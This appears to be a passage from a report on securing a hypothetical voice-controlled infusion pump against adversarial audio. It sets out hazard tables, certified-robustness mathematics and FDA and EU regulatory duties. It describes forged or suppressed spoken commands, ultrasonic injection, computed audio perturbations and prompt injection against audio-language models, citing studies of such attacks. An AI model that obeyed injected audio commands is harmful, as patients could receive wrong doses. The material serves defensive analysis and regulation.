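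### The invented pump, with the microphone as the way in

For the invented infusion pump, the loss to prevent is injury or death from the wrong amount of medicine. The two hazards that can lead to it are medicine flowing too fast and medicine flowing too slowly or stopping. The control actions are the four spoken commands, and an attacker can forge or suppress any of them through the microphone.

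| Command | Unsafe if an attacker forges it | Unsafe if an attacker suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rate | The pump prepares a rate that nobody ordered | The old rate continues after a doctor has changed it |
| Confirm | A wrong rate takes effect | A needed change never takes effect |
| Pause | A patient loses a medicine that keeps their blood pressure up | The infusion continues during an allergic reaction |
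| Resume | A medicine restarts after a nurse stopped it because of a reaction | The patient goes without treatment |

The table shows two problems that a list of attacks might miss. First, a forged "resume" can restart a harmful medicine at its normal rate, which neither of the pump's dose limits would prevent. Second, if the pump mishears "five" as "nine", a nurse would normally notice the error in the read-back and correct it, but an attacker could say "confirm" before the nurse does so. The attacker would need to forge only that one word, because the nurse gave the original command.

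The last step is to set constraints. For this pump, they could be:

- The pump starts or speeds up the motor only after someone presses its physical button.
- A separate button stops the motor without involving the speech recogniser.
- An alarm sounds immediately when a voice command slows or stops a medicine that the drug library lists as critical.
- The pump limits the total amount of medicine it delivers over several hours, however many commands it receives.

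None of these constraints depends on sound, so they apply equally to ultrasound, lasers, computed audio and a nurse's misrecognized speech. A nurse could still pause the pump or lower the rate by voice, and could dictate a higher rate before pressing the button. The alarm helps only if someone is near enough to hear it.

SAMD would probably have missed the microphone's vulnerability to ultrasonic commands. It searches for technologies under seven headings, such as firmware and communication protocol, including one that covers electromagnetic interference but none that covers sound. The CVE database mostly lists flaws in particular products, whereas ultrasonic commands work because of a squared term in the response of microphones in general.

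### What 3,000 correct commands show

The manufacturer also has to test how often the pump misunderstands people. Suppose that nurses give it 3,000 commands and it gets every one right. If the true error rate is p and the commands are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The manufacturer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. On a ward where 20 pumps each receive 30 commands a day, an error rate just under this limit would still mean about four errors a week.

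The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. If 30 nurses give 100 commands each and errors depend mainly on accent, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, so as many as one nurse in ten could have trouble with the pump.

The calculation also assumes that later commands resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker can choose a sound that doesn't. If one random sound in a billion made the pump double its rate, 3,000 random trials would have about a three in a million chance of including such a sound. Testing with known attacks is more informative, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried.

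### A guarantee from added noise

A mathematical guarantee can cover every change below a certain size, including changes that nobody has thought of. Randomised smoothing provides one by running a model on many copies of the same input, each with different random noise, and taking the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much the input can change before this answer might change. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's internal design, so it applies to neural networks of any size.

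Let σ be the typical size of the noise added to each number in the recording. Let p be the lowest plausible chance that the model gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and suppose that p is above one half. The most common answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so it is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 3.2 for 0.9993.

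The proof is based on the worst model that would still give the leading answer with probability p, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For this model, a change of size D lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The probability stays above one half as long as D is less than R. For any larger change, the worst model would switch its answer, so the guarantee can't extend further without more information about the model.

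### A worked number for spoken commands

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to one-second recordings of single words, which are much like the pump's commands. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. If the model gives the same answer on all of them, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 commands. With σ = 0.02,

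R = 0.02 × 3.2 = 0.064.

The researchers scaled each recording so that its 16,000 numbers had a typical size of 1, so the whole recording has a size of √16,000, or about 126. The guarantee therefore covers changes up to about 1/2,000 of the speech's amplitude, or 66 decibels below it. The model gave the right answer with some guarantee on 92 percent of the recordings.

This guarantee covers changes far smaller than those used by the attacks in the literature. The computed change that disrupted Whisper was 40 decibels below the speech, about 20 times the amplitude that the guarantee covers. AudioHijack's changes to speech were larger still, at about 29 decibels below the speech.

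Adding more noise extends the guarantee, but the model then has to recognise speech through that noise. Over one second the noise has a total size of about 126σ, while the guarantee covers changes only up to 3.2σ, which is 32 decibels quieter than the noise. Covering a change 40 decibels below the speech would therefore require the model to work with noise only 8 decibels below the speech. Covering a change 29 decibels below the speech would require noise louder than the speech. The √n advantage of computed changes over random noise thus limits the defence. Using 100,000 copies instead of 10,000 would extend the guarantee by only about a fifth.

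A manufacturer also has to be clear about what the guarantee covers. Some systems convert sound into a table of frequencies before adding the noise, so the guarantee covers changes to that table, not to the sound. Others clip loud values after adding the noise. Park and colleagues point out that the guarantee then applies to the model and the clipping together. In their test with the least noise, clipping lowered the share of recordings with a guarantee from 92 to 80 percent.

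### From single words to full speech

Majority voting works poorly for whole sentences. When Olivier and Raj (2021) tested it in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore took the vote word by word, using 16 copies, and trained the recogniser on noisy speech.

Without the defence, an attacker could plant a chosen sentence with a change 27 decibels quieter than the speech. Against the strongest trained version, an attacker who knew about the defence needed a louder change, only 8 decibels quieter than the speech, which people can easily hear. At that level the attack still succeeded, with only a few words wrong. The error rate on ordinary speech rose from 9.7 to 12 percent.

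Olivier and Raj also proved that if a transcript's word error rate is likely to stay below some limit on noisy copies of a recording, it is still more likely than not to stay below that limit after a small enough change to the recording. They add that this guarantee is very hard to compute in practice because it takes thousands of runs of a large model. Word error rate is also the wrong measure for an infusion pump, where a single error can turn "five" into "nine".

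The gap between proof and experiment remains wide in newer work. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studied a model that listens and talks at the same time. Attackers who knew the model's parameters could make it give a chosen response in 91.7 percent of trials. After the model was trained with specially shaped noise, they succeeded in 8.3 percent, even though they knew about the defence.

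The guarantee requires a slower version of the system and covers only changes that are at least about 26 decibels below the level at which people would start to hear them over the speech, or roughly a twentieth of the amplitude of a barely audible change. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the 26-decibel figure as an estimate. Their attacks ranged from 20 decibels below the audible level up to that level, so the guarantee covered none of them.

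### Loud and ultrasonic commands

These guarantees do not cover a loud command or a noise that drowns out the word "pause", because either one changes the recording by much more than R. Such attacks are, however, easier to hear.

The microphone has already converted an ultrasonic command into ordinary speech by the time smoothing begins. If the model gives the same result for all the noisy copies, smoothing guarantees that small disturbances won't stop the pump from misidentifying the forged command as a nurse's speech.

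The pump's dose-limit software is much easier to verify than the speech recogniser. Suppose the pump accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres per hour in steps of 0.1, its drug library contains 500 medicines, and its button is either pressed or not. That gives about 10 million combinations, and a computer can check every one. If all of them pass, no sound can make this software approve a rate above the upper limit, because the software receives only a number and the state of the button. The hospital's pharmacists still have to choose the right limits.

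## United States rules for AI medical devices

The manufacturer of the hypothetical infusion pump would need the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States, so the FDA could require a test against adversarial audio. None of the most relevant FDA documents mentions such a test. Whether the manufacturer would have to run one depends on how it and the FDA's reviewers interpret more general requirements.

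Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports a total of about 1,450 authorised AI devices. The maker of the invented pump would probably compare it with an ordinary pump with only a screen and buttons, so the microphone would be the main difference for reviewers to examine.

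### The cybersecurity guidance and the microphone

The FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. The guidance is nonbinding. It applies to devices that contain software, whether or not they can connect to a network, so it covers the pump.

The February text revises the 2025 version, partly to match a new regulation on quality management, so it was not a fresh look at AI. It mentions AI only once in about 60 pages, in a remark that the general security objectives may apply to devices that contain it. It doesn't mention microphones, speech or adversarial examples, and it uses "noise" to refer to things like electrical interference and network scanning.

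The guidance also briefly covers sensor readings. A simple thermometer, for example, needs few security measures on its own but many more in a safety-critical control loop. The FDA also recommends that companies protect the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump, and that devices check whether incoming values are within safe limits. It warns that cryptography can show that nobody altered a value in transit, but not that the value is valid. This warning applies to the attack by Bird and colleagues, in which the readings were already false when they left the sensor.

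Whether a forged spoken command counts as a cybersecurity problem depends on which FDA definition is used. The FDA defines the threat surface as every point on a system's boundary where a threat could try to enter, which includes a microphone. But its definition of cybersecurity refers to information that is stored, accessed or sent from the device to an outside recipient, and a sound arriving from the room fits none of these well. A company could cite the cybersecurity definition to justify leaving the microphone out of its analysis, though the threat surface definition seems closer to the purpose of the guidance.

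The FDA also tells companies to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic, but it makes no similar assumption about who can make sounds at the bedside.

An appendix contains the FDA's most useful recommendation for the pump: where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the device should also require a physical action outside the normal routine, such as pressing a switch. By requiring a button press with every "confirm", the maker of the invented pump could block forged commands without testing any audio attack. But the button would not help if a sound kept the pump from recognizing a genuine "pause".

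The FDA also recommends limiting access to authenticated users, for example with a password, smartcard or biometric check. Speaker verification is a biometric check, but unlike a smartcard check, it is vulnerable to an attacker who plays an imitation of a nurse's voice through a loudspeaker.

### Whether the recommended tests would find the problem

The FDA recommends several kinds of security test and asks companies to submit the results. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about the pump.

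| Recommended test | What it checks | Would it reveal adversarial audio? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat mitigation | Whether safeguards work against the threats the company has identified | Only if the company has identified sound as a threat |
| Abuse cases and unexpected inputs | Whether the device copes with misuse and strange data | Possibly, if a tester thinks of hostile sounds |
| Fuzz testing | Whether malformed or unexpected data cause a failure | Very unlikely |
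| Code and component analysis | Programming errors and known flaws in software | No |
| Penetration testing | Whether skilled testers can break in | Yes, if they attack the microphone and know how |

Fuzz testing, the method most easily mistaken for a test of adversarial audio, is good at finding damaged files that crash a program. An adversarial recording, however, is a valid recording, and random variations are a poor way to find one for the same reason that white noise rarely fools a speech recogniser.

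Penetration testing is more promising. The FDA asks companies to report the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the testing, and the methods and findings, so a reviewer could see whether anyone had attacked the microphone. But the company sets the scope, and a team that specialises in hospital networks may not own an ultrasonic loudspeaker or know how to compute a change to a recording that would fool the device.

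The guidance does include the reasoning behind adversarial testing. The FDA warns that a common type of checksum, which catches errors caused by noise, does not protect against deliberate changes to data. It also says that a software fault may be acceptable if it occurs sporadically, but not if an attacker can find it and trigger it continuously. By that logic, if the pump mishears "five" as "nine" once in a thousand commands, its maker should ask whether someone could cause the error every time.

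### Section 524B and the USB port

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding. Congress enacted it in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. As the FDA explains, the section applies when a company submits a "cyber device" for authorisation. The company must then:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure, and supply updates and patches
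- list the device's software components.

Failing to meet the second requirement is a prohibited act under the statute.

A cyber device is one that contains software, has "the ability to connect to the internet" and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the quoted phrase to include any device that could connect by any means, even unintentionally, and lists USB ports among its examples. The invented pump has no internet connection, but a technician loads its drug library from a USB stick, so the FDA would probably treat it as a cyber device. The maker's duties would then cover the whole device, including the microphone.

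The binding duty therefore depends on a port that has nothing to do with sound. If the maker removed the port and pharmacists typed the drug library in on the pump's screen, the pump might fall outside section 524B, but its microphone would be just as exposed. The FDA's broad interpretation appears only in nonbinding guidance, and a court could read the statute more narrowly.

Section 524B does not prescribe a test for any particular attack, so it would probably have more effect after someone other than the maker had demonstrated one. If researchers published a recording that changed the pump's rate, the maker would have to address the flaw under its plan, and if the flaw could cause uncontrolled risks, it would have to supply a patch as soon as possible. A patch could make the pump wait for a button press, although it couldn't remove the squared term from the microphone's response.

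Updates to the speech recogniser could receive less scrutiny. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the software's structure and connections alone, and recommends a shorter set of security documents for such changes. This is sensible for a formula that converts units, but retraining a speech recogniser can make it easier or harder to fool without changing its structure. A company could therefore replace a well-tested model with a more vulnerable one and submit little new evidence about attacks. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns when it reviews the change.

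### Model evasion in the documents about AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer to addressing adversarial audio. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by three regulatory specialists at the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the threats that the draft links to cybersecurity. They include data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model evasion, another name for an attack with adversarial examples. Engineers at the consultancy Innolitics also raised adversarial attacks as a concern in a discussion titled *10x Coffee Talk* (2025).

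The draft includes possible defences, such as adversarial training, in which a model is trained on altered inputs to learn to resist them. Hogan Lovells also lists what a company's submission should contain, including a threat model that covers AI and the results of fuzz and penetration tests. The list doesn't include a measured success rate for evasion attacks, so a company could describe the threat and its defence without showing how well the defence works.

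Hogan Lovells still calls the document a draft in an article that mentions the FDA's recognition of CR515, which 24x7 dates to February 2026. A draft shows what the FDA is considering and carries less weight than final guidance, which is also nonbinding.

AAMI's report CR515:2025 lists 15 types of threat to machine learning in medical devices and supplements the security process in the SW96 standard. One of the 15 is adversarial evasion, which Hogan Lovells describes as crafted inputs that cause misclassifications while the device is in use. The FDA recognizes the report, so a company can cite it in its submission, but using it is voluntary.

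This description fits computed audio well, but not a command sent by ultrasound or laser, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. A company that considered only the machine-learning threats could therefore test computed audio thoroughly and overlook the easier ultrasound or laser attack. It would have to identify that attack through the FDA's general advice on checking where information comes from.

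### What lawyers see in reviewers' questions

Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices. The depth of the questions often surprises companies whose products, like the invented pump, never connect to the internet, including some with a single USB port.

This observation comes from lawyers who advise companies on FDA submissions, and they give no numbers. Their examples of the new questions concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, but not hostile input to a finished device. Reviewers may ask about that too. The article is evidence that they are examining AI more closely, but weaker evidence that they would ask for a test with a loudspeaker.

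The pump's maker could ask the FDA about adversarial audio. According to Medtech Insight's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*, the agency wants companies to consult it early and often. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA also recommends that companies use its formal pre-submission feedback process to discuss security design. A written answer would help the company but not its competitors, unless someone published it.

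### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA paper's definition of generative AI as models that produce "derived synthetic content", such as text or audio. The paper probably wouldn't apply to the invented pump's recogniser, which only chooses among four commands. It would apply if the maker replaced the recogniser with an audio-language model.

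The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. One is how independently a function acts. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The first has four levels:

1. The function gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It gives information that directs someone to act.
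3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

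A pump whose language model sets the rate after a nurse says "confirm" would be at the third level, and a failure would have severe consequences. That ranking depends on the nurse being there. An attacker who forges the word "confirm" removes the supervision, and the pump then acts as if it were at the fourth level. A risk assessment should therefore cover whether an attacker could fake the supervision.

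### A proposed test that includes prompt injection

The FDA says its proposed evaluation is inspired by how physicians are trained and assessed. A company would first test its device outside the clinic using standardised tests called benchmarks. It would then confirm the device's performance in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running it on real cases without letting it affect care or, for some devices, by conducting a clinical study.

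The paper mentions manipulated inputs. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. One of them, staying within the device's intended scope, includes adversarial prompting, prompt injection and emotional manipulation. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, and attacks like AudioHijack can cause refusals.

Innolitics' summary of the ten elements doesn't mention computed changes to audio. The robustness element covers repeated runs, rephrased questions, the order of inputs and long conversations, and another element covers accents and dialects. A company could therefore test prompt injection only with plain speech. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly resisted prompt injection in plain speech, but computed audio misled it.

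A separate element for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use outside tools, covers recognising tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA asked whether tool use and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight. A pump whose model sets the motor speed through a software tool would raise both issues. The FDA would evaluate the finished device instead of the language model alone, so separate dose-limit software would count in the pump's favour. Innolitics describes a product from the company UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside, much like a pump with dose limits outside its model.

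The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. That argument is persuasive for ordinary errors but less so for attacks, because the first warning might be an injured patient. Clinicians who review a random sample of cases would probably miss a single forged command, much as sampling could miss harmful renewals in the Utah pilot. Repeating the benchmarks would be more useful if the company added newly published attacks each time.

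Manufacturers may wait a long time for firm rules. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. It also points out that the FDA's new paper does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require.

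### What commenters asked for

Comments were due by 19 October 2026. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500, and their advice differed widely. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is particularly strong for adversarial audio, because a hospital can check whether a pump recognizes its nurses' spoken commands but usually lacks the model's parameters and the expertise to compute an attack.

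The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the two axes but asked for objective criteria and worked examples so that similar devices would be placed together on the grid. It also wanted companies to test specific tasks under defined conditions of intended use, against standards developed with industry.

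The request for industry standards could lead to an agreed test for adversarial audio, since engineers who build microphones and speech recognisers would help write it. But limiting tests to conditions of intended use could exclude attacks unless they are explicitly added, because a pump is not intended to operate beside a hidden ultrasonic loudspeaker.

### Whether general duties are enough

There is a good argument that the pump's maker already has to deal with adversarial audio. The FDA's binding regulation on quality management requires companies to manage risks and validate that a device works for its intended use. Researchers have published attacks on microphones since at least 2016, and the FDA regards the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as reasonably foreseeable. If the pump is a cyber device, section 524B also requires the maker to give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

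The FDA can also enforce these duties without naming every attack in advance. Its cybersecurity guidance gives the example of nursing station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. Reviewers could ask for more data and, if the answer was inadequate, would probably find that the software was not equivalent to the older product. They could treat an untested microphone the same way. General duties can also be applied to new attacks, whereas a test written around the attacks of 2026 might soon be out of date.

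The counterargument is that, in practice, each company decides which threats to analyse, and the guidance contains many reminders about networks but none about sound. A company that does test adversarial audio must choose the attacks, the loudspeaker, the distance and the acceptable success rate. Two companies could both report robustness testing even if one played ten old attack recordings, all of which failed, and the other hired specialists to design attacks against its defences.

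Lenz also objects that the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write design requirements for generative AI, even though companies are supposed to derive their pass marks from them. For the pump, a tester could check a requirement that no sound played from two metres away can raise the rate without a button press, but a requirement that the pump be "robust to adversarial inputs" would be much harder to test.

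The gaps that Mitra and colleagues found in devices' public summaries also support the sceptical view. They suggest that a general duty to manage risk doesn't reliably lead companies to analyse attacks. Many of these devices predate section 524B, however, so newer submissions may be better.

The first argument is stronger on what the FDA may demand, but the second better describes what manufacturers will probably submit. A careful manufacturer would test the pump's microphone, and a careful reviewer could require the test if the manufacturer had skipped it, but neither is assured. The FDA could make such testing more consistent by recognising a standard that includes a specific audio test, or by describing one in its final guidance on AI. Section 524B also allows, but does not require, the FDA to add binding cybersecurity requirements by regulation.

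## European Union rules for AI medical devices and machinery

To sell the invented infusion pump in the European Union, its maker would have to deal with Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Unlike section 524B in the United States, Article 15 mentions adversarial examples by name. It will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, and it doesn't prescribe a test.

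### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the duty as one to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The article separates robustness, which concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, from cybersecurity, which concerns people who try to manipulate the system.

Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared these legal terms with those machine-learning researchers use and found shortcomings in the provisions. The 2025 version gives a new X-ray machine as an example of a change that can disrupt a model's performance without any attacker. Moving the pump to a ward with louder fans would be a similar change, whereas adversarial audio belongs under cybersecurity.

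The cybersecurity paragraph, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

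A manufacturer could argue that measures against adversarial attacks are not appropriate for a model that only reads files inside a closed hospital network. That argument would be much harder to make for a pump with an open microphone on a ward, and a court could reject it. The wording is less clear about how much a manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer could train the recogniser on adversarial audio, add a detector, or leave the recogniser unchanged and require a button press, which would arguably "control for" the attack. With the button, the manufacturer could comply without measuring how easily a sound can fool the recogniser.

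An ultrasonic command doesn't fit the third sentence well, because the recogniser makes no mistake in transcribing it. The first sentence fits better, because the attacker exploits the microphone to alter how the pump is used. That sentence is also not qualified by "where appropriate".

Another part of the Act requires testing. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), made up of member state representatives, explains in a question-and-answer document that manufacturers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. The pump's maker could, for example, require that fewer than 1 percent of attacks raise the rate, but it could also choose metrics that involve no attacker.

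Official benchmarks might narrow that choice. *Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Resistance to attack could be one such metric, although the paragraph on benchmarks doesn't mention cybersecurity.

### When a medical device counts as high-risk AI

A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. MDCG's table shows that all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need this assessment. Most class I devices, which carry the least risk, do not, and neither do devices that a hospital makes for its own use. Infusion pumps are in class IIa or IIb.

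It is less clear whether the pump meets the first condition. Software that recommends insulin doses, such as d-Nav, is a medical device in its own right, but the pump's speech recogniser is only a component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to redefine "safety component". The term now covers a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience and user assistance, unless a failure would endanger somebody.

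Voice control on the pump as designed is more than a convenience, because a misheard number could change the dose. The maker might argue otherwise, since a nurse can do everything with the buttons. That argument would be stronger if every increase needed a button press, though a recogniser that missed the word "pause" could still endanger a patient. This safer design might therefore exempt the recogniser from Article 15 altogether. The exemption would be reasonable for forged commands, but it would also remove the duty to protect genuine ones.

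The AI Act may not cover some automated insulin delivery systems. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and systems that use fixed formulas, such as OpenAPS, may not meet this definition. Even so, the false readings that Bird and colleagues injected changed the doses that OpenAPS recommended.

### The 2026 amendment

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to AI in medical devices from August 2027. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, they would have started 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 August 2028, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus*.

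Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement in early May 2026. They replaced the condition with fixed dates to make the rules clearer and more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The deadline for AI embedded in products became 2 August 2028. Parliament had also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the deal kept devices under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

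The final text confirms both points. Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

The exemption for products already on sale could matter more than the delay. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A pump launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to comply with Article 15.

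It is unclear whether retraining the speech recogniser would count as a significant change. If it does, some manufacturers may delay updates, including those that would make the recogniser harder to fool, to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change. This might include pumps for public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

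The EU amendment also introduces codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body is competent to assess. One covers machine learning that processes signals and audio, and another covers generative AI, which would apply if the pump used an audio-language model. The codes make it more likely that an assessor will understand the microphone. But MDCG explains that the usual sampling rules still apply to class IIa and IIb devices. A notified body therefore examines the technical files of representative devices only, and the pump might not be one of them.

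### What applies until 2028

The Medical Device Regulation already binds the pump's maker. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), which the group revised in 2020, collects the relevant requirements from the regulation's Annex I:

- **Section 1:** the device must be safe and effective, and its benefits must outweigh its risks.
- **Section 17.2:** the manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account.
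- **Section 17.4:** the manufacturer must set out minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access.
- **Section 18.8:** the device itself must be protected against unauthorised access.

None of these mentions AI or sound, so the maker has to decide whether a forged spoken command is a security problem. The non-binding guidance uses definitions from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Information security means protecting stored or transmitted data, which doesn't include sound in a room. Operation security means protection against the "intended corruption of procedures or workflows" with results that the owners, designers or users did not intend. A forged "confirm" fits this second definition well, and MDCG links operation security to sections 17.4 and 18.8. This gives the maker less room to ignore attacks through the microphone than the FDA's definition of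 cybersecurity does.

MDCG also advises manufacturers not to rely on security controls in the place where the device is used, so the pump's maker could not assume that the hospital will keep strangers away from the bed. The guidance warns against security that interferes with care, since staff must be able to access an implanted heart device without restrictions in an emergency. Speaker verification on the pump would need a similar exception, and an attacker could try to exploit that exception.

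OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) still listed the 2020 revision of the guidance as current in August 2026. Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' association, has asked for an update and for a harmonised standard for device cybersecurity, perhaps based on IEC 81001-5-1, the standard for secure development of health software.

In its more recent 2025 answers, MDCG acknowledges that the device rules "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The answers are more useful on human oversight. MDCG writes that a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, and dose limits in separate software fit this description fairly well. It also warns against letting people interrupt a highly autonomous surgical robot at critical moments if this would put the patient at risk. A spoken "stop" command that always works could therefore be the wrong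 design for some steps of an operation, even if no attacker forges it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under the amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Act doesn't cover medical devices, so the pump's maker can't rely on this provision.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

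Article 15 leaves the methods open, so much depends on the harmonised standards. The most relevant draft is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it was open for comment from 15 May to 15 July 2026. A related draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment at about the same time.

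The draft has a section on measures against adversarial attacks and another on adversarial testing. The headings on testing cover the choice of relevant attacks, test design and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Acceptance criteria have a separate heading.

Neither the scope nor the headings mention sound, and the draft illustrates adversarial examples with noise patterns that mislead image recognition. DIN's project page for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to include a detailed test with a loudspeaker. The pump's maker would presumably have to design that test itself, as it would under the FDA's guidance.

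The draft's definitions fit some attacks on the pump better than others. The table applies them to four cases.

| Attack | Closest term in the draft | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A computed change to a recording | Adversarial example | Well |
| A command sent by ultrasound or laser | Model evasion | Poorly, because the recogniser works correctly |
| A loud noise that drowns out "pause" | Adversarial example | Poorly, because the definition requires a small change |
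| Instructions hidden in a visitor's video | Indirect prompt injection | Well, if the pump uses an audio-language model |

Both standards could omit the second case, because the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents, which mostly concern networks, software and data.

The draft also allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the manufacturer justifies them in its documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because the mathematical guarantees available for speech cover only tiny changes.

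The drafting schedule makes a late addition less likely. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up AI standards by skipping the formal vote if the response to a draft is positive, and to deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a request made in summer 2026 for an audio test would not affect the first edition. Following the standard will give manufacturers a presumption of conformity only after it appears in the Official Journal.

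### Machinery

The AI Act lists EU product laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. For products covered by Section A laws, including medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, little of the Act applies directly, and the AI requirements must be added to the product laws instead. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

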